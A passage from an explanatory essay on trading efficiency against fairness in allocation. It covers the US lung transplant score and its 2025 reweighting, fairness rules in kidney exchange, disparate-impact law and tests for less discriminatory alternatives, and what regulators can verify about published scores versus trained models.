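| Short distance between the two hospitals | 10 | 15 |

Before the change, researchers simulated several sets of weights. In the simulations, deaths on the waiting list fell by 36% to 47%, falling more when distance counted for less and urgency for more. A committee can use simulations like these to predict the effects of each set of weights, but it still has to decide how much travel to accept for each death prevented.

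OPTN (2024) found that, for every 100 patient-years of waiting, transplants rose from 281 in the year before the change to 327 in the year after, while deaths and removals of patients who had become too sick for a transplant fell from 24 to 17. Valapour, Masotti and colleagues, in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, put the adult transplant rate at 351.7 in 2024. Their mortality figure, which counts deaths before transplant, fell to 13.4 in 2023 but rose to 16.2 in 2024. They suggest that the sickest patients got lungs quickly at first and left a healthier group waiting, so the low figure for 2023 may have been temporary.

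The score doesn't account for all of the improvement, because transplant rates had been rising since 2013 and the supply of donors also grew. The clearest drawback is that more than half of donated lungs now travel at least 500 miles, compared with less than 15% before.

A factor's share of the points is also a poor guide to its real influence. Survival after a transplant carries a quarter of the points, yet Valapour and colleagues found no clear tendency for lungs to go to patients with longer expected survival. One likely reason is that candidates differ little in expected survival. About half are expected to survive between 1,360 and 1,485 days, out of a maximum of 1,826. If points rise in proportion to days, that range is worth only 1.7 points.

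The scale within each factor also matters. Candidates under 150 cm get far more points for height than slightly taller ones, and they now receive transplants at a higher rate than candidates between 150 and 160 cm, who had the highest death rate of any height group in 2024. The first scale for blood type had to be corrected six months after the launch because transplant rates had fallen for type O patients. These patients can receive only type O lungs, and OPTN (2025) reports that about 14.5% of type O organs still went to patients with other blood types.

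Some large gaps in transplant rates remained in 2024. The rate was 271.4 for type O candidates and 907.9 for type AB, and 249.6 for Black candidates and 365.8 for white candidates. Valapour and colleagues caution that gaps by blood type and height are unfair only if equally sick patients have unequal access.

### Changing the weights

In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, reported that more lungs were going to patients out of the order set by the score. The increase coincided with the new system. According to OPTN (2026), its board responded to an HRSA directive on November 20, 2025 with an emergency change to the weights. HRSA (2026) confirmed in May that the new weights were in effect.

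Raising distance from 10 points to 15 sounds like an increase of half. But every other factor shrank, so the weight on distance relative to urgency rose by 59%. Suppose one patient earns 40% of the points for urgency and 50% of the points for distance, while another earns 25% and 80%, and they are otherwise equal. Under the original weights, the sicker patient wins by 15 to 14.25. Under the revised weights, the closer patient wins by 17.9 to 16.9. (The OPTN also replaced the scale for distance, so real patients' shares of the points may have changed too.)

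The University of Minnesota's lung transplant programme objected that the change could harm patients who are hard to match, because they often need lungs from farther away. A study by researchers at Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University, described in RT Magazine, found that policies emphasising distance lower the priority of patients with type O blood. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, complained that the board had ignored unanimous warnings from lung specialists and had not consulted the public first. Public comment closed on July 3, 2026, and the board had yet to decide whether to make the change permanent.

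Ramirez and colleagues worry that developers can weaken a requirement by lowering a coefficient and pass it off as routine tuning. The OPTN could not do this because it publishes its weights, so a shift of five points drew protests from patients, hospitals and seventeen patient organisations. The worry therefore applies to objectives that outsiders cannot see.

Lungs were the first organ to move to a composite score. The OPTN had been preparing scores for other organs, and its *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update* describes discussions of attributes, rating scales, public input and simulations. But HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) reports that the agency told the OPTN to pause related work on continuous distribution until it had dealt with out-of-order allocation.

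### Limiting the transplants lost in kidney exchange

The same conflict between the total and the worst-off is sharper in kidney exchange. Some patients are *highly sensitised*, meaning their immune systems would reject most kidneys. Suppose one volunteer donor could either start a chain of 20 transplants for ordinary patients or give a kidney to a single highly sensitised patient. If the programme must perform even a small fraction of the maximum number of transplants for sensitised patients, it has to choose the single transplant and lose 95% of the total. McElfresh and Dickerson call the proportion lost the *price of fairness*.

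A designer can also count each transplant for a sensitised patient as 1 + γ transplants. McElfresh and Dickerson object that this can also lose nearly all transplants, but in the example that happens only if γ is above 19, meaning the designer values one sensitised patient more than 20 others. They also state that weighting guarantees nothing, but the loss can never exceed γ/(1 + γ) of the total. The chosen plan's weighted total is at least the plain total of the most efficient plan, and at most 1 + γ times the chosen plan's plain total. A γ of 0.25 therefore limits the loss to 20%.

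Their own rule adapts the Hooker–Williams threshold Δ. If the two groups' numbers of transplants are within Δ of each other, a plan's score is twice the number for sensitised patients. If ordinary patients get more than Δ extra transplants, the score is the total number of transplants minus Δ. Suppose one plan gives transplants to 1 sensitised patient and 9 ordinary patients, and another gives them to 4 and 3. With Δ at 1, the plans score 9 and 8, so the rule picks the first. With Δ at 3, they score 7 and 8, so it picks the second and loses 3 transplants out of 10. When the most efficient plan favours ordinary patients, the fraction of transplants lost is at most 2Δ divided by that plan's total.

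McElfresh and Dickerson tested the rules on 314 real exchanges from 2010 to 2016, varying the chance that each planned transplant could go ahead. Fairness greatly reduces the expected number of transplants when that chance is low, because sensitised patients often need longer swaps and a swap fails if any part of it does. At a 50% chance, a two-way swap produces 0.5 transplants on average and a three-way swap 0.375. With Δ set to a tenth of the best total, their rule kept the loss within 20%, but in the worst cases it gave sensitised patients nothing.

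This weakness is partly inherent in the rule, because Δ compares numbers of patients rather than rates. If a pool has 2 sensitised patients and 20 others, any plan that helps most of the others creates a gap between the two groups larger than a small Δ, and the rule ranks all such plans by their totals alone. The rule suits a policymaker only if she cares more about limiting the loss than about guaranteeing something to the patients who are hardest to match.

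### Why laws set conditions

A court has to decide whether someone broke the law, so laws usually set conditions to meet rather than quantities to maximise. A lender can check in advance whether it complies with a ban, and a rejected applicant can point to a violation. If the law told lenders only to balance profit and fairness well, neither side could be sure whether the lender had complied. Legislators may also want to protect some rights whatever the loss to other goals, as Rawls does with basic liberties.

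Legal limits on the use of traits such as race and sex can apply to the objective as well as the inputs. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues warn that in some American settings the law forbids optimising for parity between protected groups, and that officials may have to rely on geography or income instead. In Santa Clara, the office might equalise spending between neighbourhoods. This would help Vietnamese clients who live far from the courthouse, but it would also pay for white clients in the same neighbourhoods and miss Vietnamese clients who live near the courthouse. The office would probably have to give up more court appearances to narrow the ethnic gap by the same amount as it would by targeting ethnicity directly.

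American law also has rules about *disparate impact*, which occurs when a practice that treats everyone alike harms one group more than another. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, as amended in 1991, an employer must show that such a practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, a worker can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers kept their own right to sue.

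The search for a less discriminatory alternative reverses the usual roles of fairness and performance by treating the employer's legitimate goal as the constraint and the disparity as the quantity to reduce. According to Wilms and Heitz, the question for a court is whether the decision-maker could have achieved its goal with less inequality. An expert can answer this using their frontier, which is the set of best possible combinations of performance and fairness. The expert estimates how the chances of success are distributed in each group, calculates the frontier, and checks whether the employer's policy falls short of it.

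A shortfall does not prove that a lawful alternative exists, because the frontier includes policies with a separate threshold for each group, which the law may forbid. The expert would need a second frontier that excludes the forbidden policies. The tests by Auerbach, Liang and colleagues and by Liu and Molinari are useful because they can compare an algorithm with a restricted set of alternatives.

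Applying the law also sometimes requires an exchange rate between profit and fairness. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of one group and 40% of another, and a different model would approve 58% and 48% with the same profit. The second model is plainly a less discriminatory alternative. If it cut profit by 1%, someone would have to decide whether it still met the lender's goal, and therefore how much profit a smaller gap in approval rates is worth.

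### What a regulator can check

A regulator can check whether a model meets a constraint on results by looking only at that model's decisions. The lender's first model fails the four-fifths rule because one group's approval rate of 40% is only 67% of the other's 60%, and the second passes at 83%.

An objective is just as easy to check if it is a published score that ranks people directly. The lung score puts every candidate in order, so a regulator can compare each transplant with that order. HRSA now produces compliance reports on all 55 organisations that recover organs from donors. A departure from the order isn't always misconduct, since an organisation may skip patients to avoid wasting a lung, but the regulator can see it and ask for a reason.

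A trained model is harder to check because its objective ranks candidate models rather than people. Unless the lender discloses its data and training procedure, as Rambachan and colleagues propose, the regulator has to trust the lender's list of candidate models, and the lender could leave off a better but less profitable model it had found.
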